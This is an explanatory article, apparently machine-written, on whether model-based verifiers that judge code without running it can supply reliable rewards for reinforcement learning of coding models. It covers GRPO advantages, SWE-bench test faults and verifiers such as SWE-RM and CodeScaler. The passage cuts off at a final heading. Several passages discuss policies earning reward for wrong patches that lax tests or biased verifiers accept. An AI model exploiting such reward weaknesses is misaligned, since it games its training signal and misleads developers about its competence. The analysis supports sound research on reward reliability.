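# Can code be judged reliably enough without running it to train coding models by reinforcement learning?

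## How a coding model learns from rewards

Coding models are large language models that write and repair software. Their developers first train them to predict text, much of it public code. Many developers then add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks, an automatic procedure scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This score, called the reward, usually comes from running tests, with 1 for a program that passes and 0 for one that fails. Since 2025 several research groups have tried to replace the test run with a second model that scores the code only by reading it. Whether that works depends on how often the second model is wrong, whether it tends to pass bad programs or fail good ones, and how wrong rewards affect training.

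### One training step

The model being trained is called the *policy*. In a training step, the policy attempts a task several times. Each complete attempt, which ends in a program or a change to a program, is called a *rollout*. The rollouts differ because a language model picks each token (a word or part of one) partly at random. A *verifier*, which can be a test run or another model, judges each rollout and gives it a reward. The training algorithm then compares the rewards and changes the policy's parameters.

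Much current work makes this comparison with GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. PPO, the older algorithm on which it builds, needs an extra model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without the extra model and uses the average reward of the group as its yardstick. Each rollout gets an *advantage*:

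advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

All tokens in a rollout share the same advantage, so the algorithm cannot single out the line that broke the program. The update makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage produces a larger change. To keep a step from going too far, the algorithm clips large changes in a token's probability and applies a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from an earlier copy of itself.

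If two of eight rollouts are correct and the verifier makes no mistakes, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, and there are three times as many wrong rollouts as correct ones, so each correct rollout carries three times the weight of a wrong one. A correct rollout's advantage would be about +2.65 if it were the only correct one in the eight, and +1 if there were four.

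(The exact values depend on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation, as statisticians do for samples, turns +1.73 and −0.58 into +1.62 and −0.54. Nothing in the argument hangs on this.)

If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task in that step. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) works out the general case for rewards of 0 and 1. Leaving the two brakes aside, the update from one task points away from the average rejected rollout and towards the average accepted one, and the standard deviation of the rewards scales its length. The standard deviation is 0.433 in the example, peaks at 0.5 when the group splits evenly, and is zero when the group is unanimous. Bay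 and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups are unanimous with eight rollouts per problem, for a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates.

The GRPO formula uses rewards but no separate measure of correctness, so it reinforces a broken program with a reward of 1 as strongly as a working program with the same reward.

### Patches, tests and environments

Some training tasks ask for a short self-contained program, but the work on verifiers mostly concerns the harder task of repairing a large existing codebase. The standard format for these repair tasks comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes) from 12 popular Python projects and turned 2,294 of them into tasks. The policy receives an issue, which is a bug report or feature request in ordinary language, and the repository as it stood before the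 fix. An average repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests. Many later papers use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked.

The policy's answer is a *patch*, a file that lists which lines to remove from the source code and which to add. The *reference patch* is the fix that the project's developers merged, excluding their edits to test files. Reference patches average 33 changed lines in 1.7 files, though some are very small. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) discusses an issue in the web framework Django, which mishandled two-digit years for dates before the year 1000. One patch that works replaces a single line. It takes the remainder of the year after division by 100 and prints it with two digits, so that 476 becomes 76. To count as correct, a patch must pass two kinds of tests, but it need not resemble the reference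 patch.

*Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in, so they check whether a patch solves the reported problem. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the fix, which guards against patches that break something else. Jimenez and colleagues ran each task's tests before and after applying the reference patch, and kept only tasks with at least one fail-to-pass test. The median task has 51 further tests of existing behaviour. The average number of fail-to-pass tests is 9.1, but a few extreme cases raise it. Only 40% of tasks have two or more, so in most tasks a single test distinguishes a patch that solves the problem from one that merely breaks nothing.

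Tests need an *environment* to run in, which includes the right version of the programming language, the right versions of every library the project depends on, and a program that launches the tests and reads the results. Each repository needs its own environment, and old versions of a repository often need different ones. Jimenez and colleagues set these up by hand for every release version, following the projects' installation guides, and then discarded roughly half of the candidate tasks because they failed checks. Today the environment usually comes as a Docker image, a packaged copy of an operating system with everything installed. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines the *test-based reward* as 1 if the tests pass in this environment with the patch applied, and 0 if they do not.

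Nearly all the research on verifiers treats the test run as the "gold standard". When a paper reports how often a verifier is right, "right" means that it agreed with the tests. If a faulty test gives the wrong result and the verifier judges the code correctly, the disagreement still counts as the verifier's error.

### Verifiers that do not run the code

An *execution-free verifier* judges a rollout without running the repository's code or its tests. It can still read any file, search for every place that calls a changed function, and check that the patch is valid syntax, since parsing code does not run it. Zeng and colleagues' verifier explores the repository with read-only search commands. Ugare and Chandra give theirs a command line and up to 100 steps, and let it run its own small Python scripts, for example to test how a regular expression handles an unusual input. They do not install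 the project's dependencies, and they disable git, the version-control program, so that the verifier cannot look through the project's history.

Verifiers also differ in their inputs, which affect the difficulty of judging a patch at least as much. Zeng and colleagues give their verifier the issue and the reference patch. Ugare and Chandra give theirs the reference patch and the source code of the fail-to-pass tests. The verifier in *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) receives a log of everything the policy did, followed by the final patch, without the reference patch or the tests. A verifier that has the reference patch can compare two patches instead of judging one from scratch, but it can only be used on tasks that somebody has already solved.

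Some verifiers answer yes or no, while others return a score between 0 and 1. Shum and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both have the model end its judgement with one token that stands for "correct" or "incorrect". The score is the probability of the "correct" token divided by the combined probability of the two. This score can replace the 1 or 0 from a test run in the GRPO formula. Zeng and colleagues use it this way, after averaging several independent judgements of the same patch to steady the reward.

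### Measuring a verifier's mistakes

Suppose that a verifier scores eight rollouts, two of them correct, and accepts every rollout that scores 0.5 or more.

| Rollout | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Score | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Accepted? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

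The *base rate* is the share of rollouts that are correct, here 2 in 8, or 25%. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong rollouts that the verifier accepts, here 1 in 6 (rollout C), or about 17%. The *false negative rate* is the share of correct rollouts that it rejects, here zero. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 7 in 8, or 87.5%.

If the threshold is raised to 0.8, the verifier no longer accepts C, but it also rejects B. Accuracy is still 87.5%, while the false positive rate falls to zero and the false negative rate rises to 50%. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but they affect training differently. The policy earns a reward for a broken program at the lower threshold and misses a reward for a working one at the higher threshold.

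Accuracy is also hard to interpret without the base rate, which is the share of rollouts that are correct. A verifier that rejects everything is 75% accurate on these eight rollouts but would be 50% accurate on a set that is half correct. Even when accuracy stays the same, the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong can change. A verifier that accepts 7% of incorrect rollouts and rejects 7% of correct ones is 93% accurate on any mix. If half the rollouts are correct, 7% of those it accepts are wrong, but this rises to 40% if only one in ten is correct, as on a hard task.

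*AUC* ("area under the curve") doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is a perfect ordering and 0.5 is chance. The table contains 2 × 6 = 12 such pairs. A scores higher than all six wrong rollouts, and B scores higher than all but C, so the AUC is 11/12, or 0.92. Halving all the scores doesn't change their order, so the AUC stays at 0.92. But with a threshold of 0.5, the verifier would then reject every rollout, and its accuracy would fall to 75%.

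This is why an accuracy and an AUC cannot be ranked against each other. Zeng and colleagues report an AUC of 81.0 on SWE-bench Verified (many papers multiply the figure by 100). This is not a percentage of correct verdicts, so it does not show a worse result than the 93% accuracy of Ugare and Chandra. Converting it to such a percentage would require a threshold, the base rate and the two error rates at that threshold. Even then, the two groups judged different patches with different information. Papers also use the terms inconsistently, and Shum and colleagues report AUC as "accuracy".

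*Calibration* is how closely a verifier's scores match the share of rollouts that are correct. Among rollouts with a score of 0.9, about 90% should be correct; Shum and colleagues give the example of a verifier for which only 60% are. To measure the mismatch, they sort the scores into ten bins, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct rollouts, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. This average is the expected calibration error, and lower is better. A verifier can order rollouts perfectly and still be poorly calibrated, as when every score is halved. Halving would do no harm under GRPO, because the group's mean and standard deviation halve as well, leaving the advantages unchanged. A distortion affects the update only if it is uneven within a group.

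### The claim of March 2026

In a March 2026 paper, Ugare and Chandra of Meta report that their verifier agreed with the test run on 93% of 200 patches, which they describe as "approaching the reliability needed for execution-free RL reward signals". This wording implies that training needs a particular level of reliability and that 93% is close to it. They do not say what that level is, or whether it is a level of accuracy, a limit on false positives, or something that varies with the base rate. They write "approaching" in the abstract, but in the conclusion they present the same 93% as already "enabling execution-free feedback for RL training pipelines".

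Ugare and Chandra also did not train a policy on the verifier's verdicts. Their evidence is the verifier's agreement with tests on a fixed set of 200 patches, which they selected so that half were correct. In training, the share of correct patches depends on the policy's skill and the tasks, and it changes as the policy improves. The 200 patches came from an existing coding agent that had never received a reward from this verifier, so it had no chance to adapt to the verifier's mistakes.

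## Why replace test runs, and how often tests are wrong

The main reason to judge code without running it is to avoid building an environment for every repository. Software can do part of this work, but Zeng and colleagues note that even advanced pipelines succeed on only a limited share of candidate repositories (they don't give a number). Many private, corporate and old codebases have no reproducible environment, or too few tests to judge a patch by, so only an execution-free reward is possible for them.

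The argument is plausible, but the experiments of Zeng and colleagues do not test it on code of this kind. Their training tasks have working environments, since one of their comparison runs took its rewards from tests. Their verifier also benefits from existing tests without running them, because its instructions for exploring a repository list them first among the evidence to look for. It would lack that evidence in a codebase without tests. The method also still requires some set-up work, because the verifier learned from patches for about 3,700 issues whose tests somebody had already run, although this work is done once rather than for every new repository.

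### What the policy loses without an environment

An execution-free verifier saves much less if the policy still needs an environment to run code in. The policy usually works inside the same Docker image in which the tests later run, so it can reproduce a bug, try a fix and rerun the project's existing tests before submitting. Developers can avoid building that image only if the policy also works without it.

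Zeng and colleagues compared the share of tasks that four large models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4) solved in the full environment with the share they solved in a bare Ubuntu Linux image that had the repository but none of its dependencies. They used SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual (other programming languages) and SWE-bench Pro (larger changes). Without the dependencies, the share solved fell by 3.0 to 13.9 percentage points, with a mean of 7.1. For GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four, it fell by only 3 to 4 points on each benchmark.

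The model being trained, Qwen3.5-9B, is much smaller, with nine billion parameters. Before training, it solves 59.6% of SWE-bench Verified with the environment and 50.2% without. The loss is moderate, but the lower base rate of correct solutions also means that a larger share of the solutions a verifier accepts are wrong.

Training without full environments may do more harm in compiled languages. Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of the small model on recorded rollouts, one using full environments and the other using the bare image. The two copies scored within 2.5 points of each other on Python, Go, JavaScript, Java and PHP, but the copy trained on rollouts from full environments scored 7.0 points higher on Rust and 13.3 points higher on C. Zeng and colleagues suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that this is because a compiler reports type errors and failed links while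 the policy is still working, whereas a policy in the bare image has to infer them from the source. On C++, also a compiled language, the copy trained on bare-image rollouts scored 8.3 points higher, but the benchmarks have only 12 C++ tasks, so that gap is a single task.

### The time each check takes

Speed is a weak reason to replace test runs on repository tasks. Zeng and colleagues timed 7,680 rollouts during reinforcement learning with three sources of reward: their own verifier, an older verifier that scores text without looking at the repository, and test runs. The policy took an average of 2,308 seconds, about 38 minutes, to produce a rollout, and computing the reward added between 41 and 180 seconds. Their verifier took 7.2% of the total time, or about 180 seconds, so it was apparently slower than running the tests. Total times barely differed between the three because each training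 step has to wait for its slowest rollouts, some of which run until the time limit.

These clock times don't account for hardware. For each patch, the verifier runs two to four sub-agents to search the repository, all on a nine-billion-parameter model, and it does all this twice. A model of that size needs graphics processors, but most test suites don't. Any savings from an execution-free verifier on repository tasks therefore come from reduced set-up.

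For short programs, judging code without running it can be faster than testing it. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that scores a solution to a programming-contest problem in a single pass. It took 0.31 seconds per problem to score eight candidate programs, against 3.20 seconds for a method based on tests. Most of that tenfold difference comes from having a model write the tests, which many training sets do not need. Over 467 problems, writing the tests took 979 seconds and running them took 517, while the verifier took 146. If the tests already exist, the verifier is only about 3.5 times as fast. Zhu and colleagues measured these times while picking the best of several answers, not during training.

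### A finer signal than pass or fail

Shum and colleagues give a different reason, which is that a score between 0 and 1 can rank patches that get the same test result. A test run returns 0 for both a near miss and a patch that does nothing useful, and 1 for every patch that passes. Under GRPO, ranking would matter most when all eight rollouts fail, because identical test rewards produce no update and differing scores do.

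What the policy learns from such an update depends on what the scores measure. Verifiers mostly learn from pass-or-fail labels; Shum and colleagues, for example, label each rollout by the result of its fail-to-pass tests. A patch that scores 0.3 is therefore estimated to be more likely to pass than one that scores 0.1, but it may not be closer to a working fix. GRPO also magnifies small differences, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose eight patches are all wrong, and seven score 0.02 while one scores 0.06. The last one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct rollout in a group of eight would get from a test run, so GRPO would reinforce this wrong patch as strongly as a correct one.

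Zhu and colleagues tried giving programs partial credit in the labels used to train their verifier. In one version, a program counted as a good example if it passed more than 70% of its tests. A policy trained with that verifier averaged 37.9% on four benchmarks, compared with 38.6% when only a full pass counted. Partial credit did better on CodeContests and CodeForces, two sets of contest problems, but lost nearly five points on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower average to label noise, because a program that passes most of its tests may contain further errors that the tests never reach. A program that passes all of its tests may also contain such errors.

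### Tests that reject correct patches

SWE-bench takes its tests from the pull request that fixed the issue. Developers write such tests to check their own fix and have no reason to make them accept every other fix that would work. If a test depends on an incidental detail of the reference patch, it fails correct patches that lack that detail. These failures are false negatives when the test run is used as a verifier.

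OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports how common this is among hard tasks. In 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, partly to weed out unfair tests, and OpenAI then selected 500 for SWE-bench Verified. In the new audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description for at least 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only a particular implementation, and in another 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the description did not mention.

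One task asks for a change to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show the types that programmers declared. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the developers added in their fix but the task never mentions. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any checks run. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three separate issues in the algebra library SymPy, and its tests cover all three although its description covers only one.

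The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them, and unfair tests are one cause of such failures. If the remaining 362 tasks were all sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be about 16%. Tasks with lax tests were unlikely to be chosen, because models tend to pass them.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro differently, as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents could run the tests and inspect the repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of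 the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use SWE-bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so these percentages exclude any broken tasks that the filter missed.

In this audit, "broken" covers vague or misleading descriptions as well as bad tests, including tests that are too lax. The engineers named thin coverage as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews. Thin coverage is harder to spot by inspection because reviewers have to notice which checks are missing.

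### Tests that accept wrong patches

A more direct way to find lax tests is to run more tests on patches that have already passed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, did this with 877 passing patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When Wang and colleagues ran the rest of each repository's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed.

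They then had a language model write tests on which a patch and the reference patch give different results, and it found such tests for 29.6% of the patches. Different behaviour is not necessarily wrong, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not settle the other 51. From this they extrapolate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong. One of the 22 was meant to fix a bug in SymPy, which raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with a certain option switched off. The patch skips the check for imaginary coordinates whenever that option is off. It passes the tests, but SymPy then also accepts points whose coordinates really are imaginary.

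Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a higher share among newer agents. They used GPT-5 to write extra tests, first for code around the reference patch that existing tests did not exercise. GPT-5 then wrote subtly broken versions of the reference patch that still passed, and tests to catch them. The extra tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. Agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16.5 points on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

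Extra tests can also be unfair. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand, found 53 in which the new tests depended on details of the reference patch, and rewrote those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. Yu and colleagues' leading example is a Django task that asks for the database password to be passed through an environment variable, which accepts only text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion but passed the original test, because it used a password that was already text. They fail if the password is a number. But the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords, so a strict auditor might say that the new test checks an unstated requirement.

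The 19.8% is the share of accepted patches that are wrong. The same data also give a rough estimate of the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong patches that the tests accept. Thirty agents each attempted 500 tasks, and 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts failed the original tests. If all of those were wrong, adding the 2,184 wrong patches that passed gives 6,143 wrong attempts, of which the tests accepted about 36%. With the lower count of 1,683 wrong patches that passed, the rate is about 30%. Both figures would be higher if some of the failed attempts were correct, as the audits of over-specific tests suggest. However, these were strong agents, whose wrong patches tend to be nearly correct. A weaker policy makes more obvious mistakes, and tests probably catch more of those.

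### What agreement with tests measures

These errors pass into verifiers through their training labels. Zeng and colleagues had a stronger model judge patches, and they trained their verifier only on the examples where the model's verdict matched the test result. When thin tests passed a wrong patch, they discarded the example if the stronger model rejected the patch and kept it if the model approved. A verifier that sees the reference patch could also learn the unfair requirements, because a name like `get_annotation` appears in that patch and candidate patches without it tend to fail.

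There is some evidence that weak tests do harm in this way. Zhu and colleagues built two versions of their verifier, one from contest problems with carefully checked tests and one from synthetic problems with machine-written tests. They then used each version to train the same model on a third set of problems. The model trained with the second version scored 0.7, 2.6 and 4.4 points lower on the three benchmarks they report. The two sources differ in their problems as well as their tests, so the tests may not account for the whole gap.

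The scores reported for verifiers have the same weakness. Zeng and colleagues measured their AUC on 776 patches labelled by running tests. Ugare and Chandra's 93% is also a rate of agreement with tests. Their verifier reads the fail-to-pass tests, so its task is closer to predicting a test result than to judging whether a patch is right.

A verifier that agrees with the tests on 93% of patches may be more or less than 93% accurate, depending on where the disagreements fall. Half of Ugare and Chandra's 200 patches passed the tests, and their verifier disagreed with the tests on 14. Suppose that 15 of the passing patches were wrong, which is close to the lower of the two shares that Yu and colleagues found, and that the tests made no other mistakes. If all 14 disagreements were on those 15 patches, the verifier was right about 199 of the 200 and much more accurate than the tests. If none were,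 it was wrong about 29 patches, and its accuracy was 85.5%. Agreement is 93% in both cases, so telling them apart would require judging the disputed patches without relying on the same tests.

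## Verifiers that score code from the text they are given

### Similarity to the reference patch

The simplest execution-free verifier compares the text of a patch with the text of the reference patch. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used this comparison as the reward to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The policy received an issue, the full text of the files that the developers had changed, and some related unchanged files, and had to write the edits. A rollout in the wrong format got a reward of −1. Any other rollout got a score between 0 and 1 from `SequenceMatcher`, a standard Python tool for comparing sequences.

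The tool finds the longest stretch that two texts share, repeats the search on either side of it, and adds up the lengths. If M characters match and the two texts have T characters between them:

similarity = 2M ÷ T

The lines `if x is None:` and `if x is not None:` have 13 and 17 characters. All 13 characters of the first line appear in the same order in the second, so the similarity is 2 × 13 ÷ 30, or 0.87, although the two conditions are opposites.

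A correct patch can score much lower when it is written differently from the reference patch. Zeng and colleagues describe a bug in the colour of an axis label in matplotlib, a Python plotting library. The reference patch introduces a helper variable, while the candidate patch writes the same condition inline. The candidate passes the tests, but its similarity to the reference is only 0.468. Training with GRPO could then make the policy less likely to produce the correct patch. If the other seven rollouts in its group were wrong but closer to the reference patch's wording, and all scored 0.6, the correct patch would get an advantage of −2.65.

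Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep the policy from exploring fixes that work but look different. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that text similarity tends to be an unreliable guide when the score is below 0.5, as it is for the matplotlib patch. Its alternative reward comes from a language model that judges whether the two patches do the same thing, and this reward remained useful when the wording differed.

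A stricter comparison does not help. Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a patch identical to the reference and 0 for any other patch. This almost eliminates false positives but also rejects nearly every correct patch, and the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training.

The DeepSWE Verifier, a language model trained to judge rollouts, also misjudged the matplotlib patch, scoring it 0.035. Shum and colleagues list this verifier as reading the policy's log and final patch but no reference patch. If that is right, the reference patch's wording cannot explain the low score. Zeng and colleagues attribute the error to the verifier's lack of access to the repository. Their own verifier searched the code, found that the fix reached both the horizontal and the vertical axis, and scored the patch 0.996. They chose this case to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show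 how often such errors occur.

### Scoring a log of the whole rollout

Shum and colleagues' verifier, SWE-RM, takes as input a log of every command the policy issued and every response it got, followed by the final patch. It is then prompted to judge whether the policy resolved the user's request, and it outputs a single token, YES or NO, without first writing out any reasoning. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

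To train it, Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 rollouts from three policies, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They labelled the rollouts by running tests. Many had failed, broken off early or contained faulty tool calls, which left about 100,000 usable rollouts from around 170 repositories. Two earlier verifiers of this kind were trained on far less data, one on about 2,600 examples from 11 repositories and the other on about 3,300 from 10.

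Shum and colleagues also dropped every task that no rollout had solved, because such tasks typically have unfair tests or incomplete descriptions. The filter presumably removes some sound but very hard tasks too, so the verifier is trained on fewer of the tasks where wrong patches are most common.

They compared versions of the verifier partly by letting each one choose among up to 32 rollouts per task and counting how many tasks the chosen rollouts solved. Versions trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes did worse with more rollouts to choose from, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong rollout that scores higher than the correct ones. The choices improved up to about 25,000 training examples and only slightly after that. More data also reduced the expected calibration error, from 0.481 with 500 examples to about a seventh of that with 100,000.

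The ratio of correct to wrong rollouts in the training data had little effect on how well the verifier ranked rollouts but a large effect on its calibration. On rollouts from Qwen3-Coder-Max, the stronger of the two Qwen policies, a verifier trained on two correct rollouts for every wrong one had an AUC of 0.755 and a calibration error of 0.121. A verifier trained on eight wrong rollouts for every correct one had an AUC of 0.738 and a calibration error of 0.541.

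A likely reason is that the verifier learns roughly what share of rollouts is correct in its training data. That share was 11% for the second version, whereas Qwen3-Coder-Max solves 67% of the tasks. Scoring every rollout at 0.11 would give a calibration error of about 0.56, close to the measured value. This explanation is incomplete, since a ratio of 1:2 gave worse calibration than 1:4, but it suggests that a verifier calibrated on one policy may be poorly calibrated on a stronger or weaker one, including the same policy later in training.

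Long logs are a practical obstacle because they may not fit in a verifier's context window. Only 12.5% of the rollouts fit in 32,000 tokens, the limit of several earlier verifiers, while 88.3% fit in 64,000 and almost all fit in 128,000. When Shum and colleagues widened the window from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens, the share of tasks solved by the chosen rollouts rose from 66.8% to 74.4%. The lower figure is about what Qwen3-Coder-Max achieves with no verifier, as expected when only 0.5% of its rollouts fit in 16,000 tokens.

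### How well SWE-RM orders rollouts

Shum and colleagues tested SWE-RM and two earlier verifiers on rollouts from three policies on SWE-bench Verified. Each cell gives the AUC, with the expected calibration error in brackets.

| Verifier | OpenHands-LM-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym Verifier | 0.718 (0.164) | 0.776 (0.223) | 0.752 (0.283) |
| DeepSWE Verifier | 0.732 (0.118) | 0.758 (0.124) | 0.740 (0.139) |
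| SWE-RM | 0.748 (0.080) | 0.783 (0.051) | 0.768 (0.047) |

SWE-RM is best in every column, but it still ranks the incorrect rollout above the correct one in 22% to 25% of pairs. The SWE-Gym Verifier, trained on 2,636 examples, comes within 0.03 of SWE-RM's AUC on all three policies. SWE-RM has a clearer advantage in calibration, with an error between a sixth and a half of the SWE-Gym Verifier's. The two verifiers also have different base models and context windows, so SWE-RM's larger training set is only one possible cause of these differences. Some of Shum and colleagues' experimental versions ranked the Qwen3-Coder-Flash rollouts better than the final SWE-RM did, with an AUC of up to 0.814.

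These AUCs may also overstate how useful the scores are for GRPO. Shum and colleagues computed each AUC over 16,000 pooled rollouts, 32 for each of 500 tasks, so most of the pairs compared are rollouts on different tasks. A verifier can rank many of those pairs correctly just by giving higher scores on easier tasks. Suppose a policy solves one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the verifier scores every rollout on the first task 0.9 and every rollout on the second 0.1. Its AUC is 0.90, with ties counted as half, but its scores don't separate correct patches from wrong ones on the same task. GRPO would get no training signal from them because all the scores in each group are equal.

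SWE-RM can also help tell correct rollouts from incorrect ones on the same task. When it picks one of 32 rollouts per task, the share of tasks solved rises from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Max. A random pick would leave both shares unchanged. However, this measures only whether the top-scoring rollout is correct, and GRPO uses the scores of the whole group. An AUC computed separately for each task would be more informative.

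A verifier's AUC also depends on which models and agent programs produced the rollouts it judges. Zeng and colleagues tested the same two earlier verifiers on 500 rollouts from SWE-bench Verified, drawn from several models running in two different agent programs. The SWE-Gym Verifier's AUC was 61.0 and the DeepSWE Verifier's was 66.7, both well below their scores in the table. A third verifier, the OpenHands Critic, was slightly below chance at 48.6. On tasks from Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages, none of the four earlier verifiers Zeng and colleagues tested scored above 62.9. They did not test SWE-RM, so its 0.783 cannot be compared with the 81.0 they report for their own verifier.

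### Comparing programs in pairs

Contest programs are easier to judge from text because a program and its problem statement contain nearly everything that matters. CodeScaler, the verifier of Zhu and colleagues, learned to judge them from pairs. Each pair consists of a correct program c⁺ and a wrong program c⁻ for the same problem. The verifier gives each program a score r, which can be any number, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the first program is the better one:

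P(c⁺ is better) = σ(r(c⁺) − r(c⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −ln σ(r(c⁺) − r(c⁻))

If the correct program scores 2 points higher than the wrong one, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 2.13 if the wrong program scores 2 points higher.

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged. A score of 4 may therefore be good on one problem and poor on another. GRPO can still use these scores because it subtracts the group's average. Pairwise training also trains the verifier to distinguish between attempts at the same task, which is what GRPO needs. SWE-RM instead learns from one rollout at a time, so it can lower its loss partly by recognising easy tasks.

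Zhu and colleagues built the pairs from programs written during an earlier training run, in which they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and test-based rewards on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 contest problems with checked tests. They discarded programs from the first 100 of 250 steps and built 52,574 pairs from the rest. They counted a program as correct only if it passed all its tests. The programs ranged widely in quality because the model improved during the run.

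They also added pairs, equal to about 30% of the data, in which the bad program solved a different problem. These pairs are meant to stop a policy from earning rewards with good code that has nothing to do with the task. Adding them raised the AUC from 0.911 to 0.990 on a test set that included such mismatches. Code for the wrong problem is easy to spot, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the verifier detects subtle bugs.

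A test run automatically fails a program that doesn't parse, but a language model may give it a high score because it looks plausible. Zhu and colleagues therefore check each response before scoring it. The response must contain exactly one block of code, and a parser must be able to build a syntax tree from that code. If either check fails, the reward is 0. For valid programs they transform the score:

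reward = ln(1 + eʳ)

Without this step, a valid program with a raw score of −3 would get a lower reward than a broken one, whose reward is 0. The formula turns −3 into 0.05 and 0 into 0.69, and leaves 10 almost unchanged, so every valid program gets a higher reward than any broken one. The order among valid programs stays the same.

CodeScaler had an AUC of 0.879 on programs that Qwen3-8B-Base generated while training on DeepCoder. Its average score was 10.94 for correct programs and 3.77 for wrong ones, and the top-scoring program in a group was correct 79.8% of the time. CodeScaler's training pairs came from the same policy and problem set, and Zhu and colleagues do not say whether they held these programs out of training. If CodeScaler was trained on them, the AUC partly reflects memorization. Zhu and colleagues report no calibration error to support calling the rewards "well-calibrated",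 and a Bradley-Terry score is not a probability of being correct.

CodeScaler's mistakes may be related to program length and algorithmic keywords. Zhu and colleagues found that wrong programs that scored highest in their groups were 28% longer than correct programs that scored highest, and contained 37% more algorithmic keywords. Correct programs that scored lowest in their groups were about half as long as wrong ones that scored lowest.

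In one problem, the task is to find the minimum number of swaps between neighbouring balls in a row that puts all the white balls to the left of the black ones. A correct solution of 278 characters scored 3.97, while a 661-character solution that sorts the balls in the wrong order scored 7.53. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the verifier gives longer programs higher scores partly because of their length. The group averages are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because hard problems tend to need longer programs and also lead to more wrong ones. Comparing correct and wrong programs for the same problems, at matched lengths, would separate the two explanations.

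### Where the test runs went

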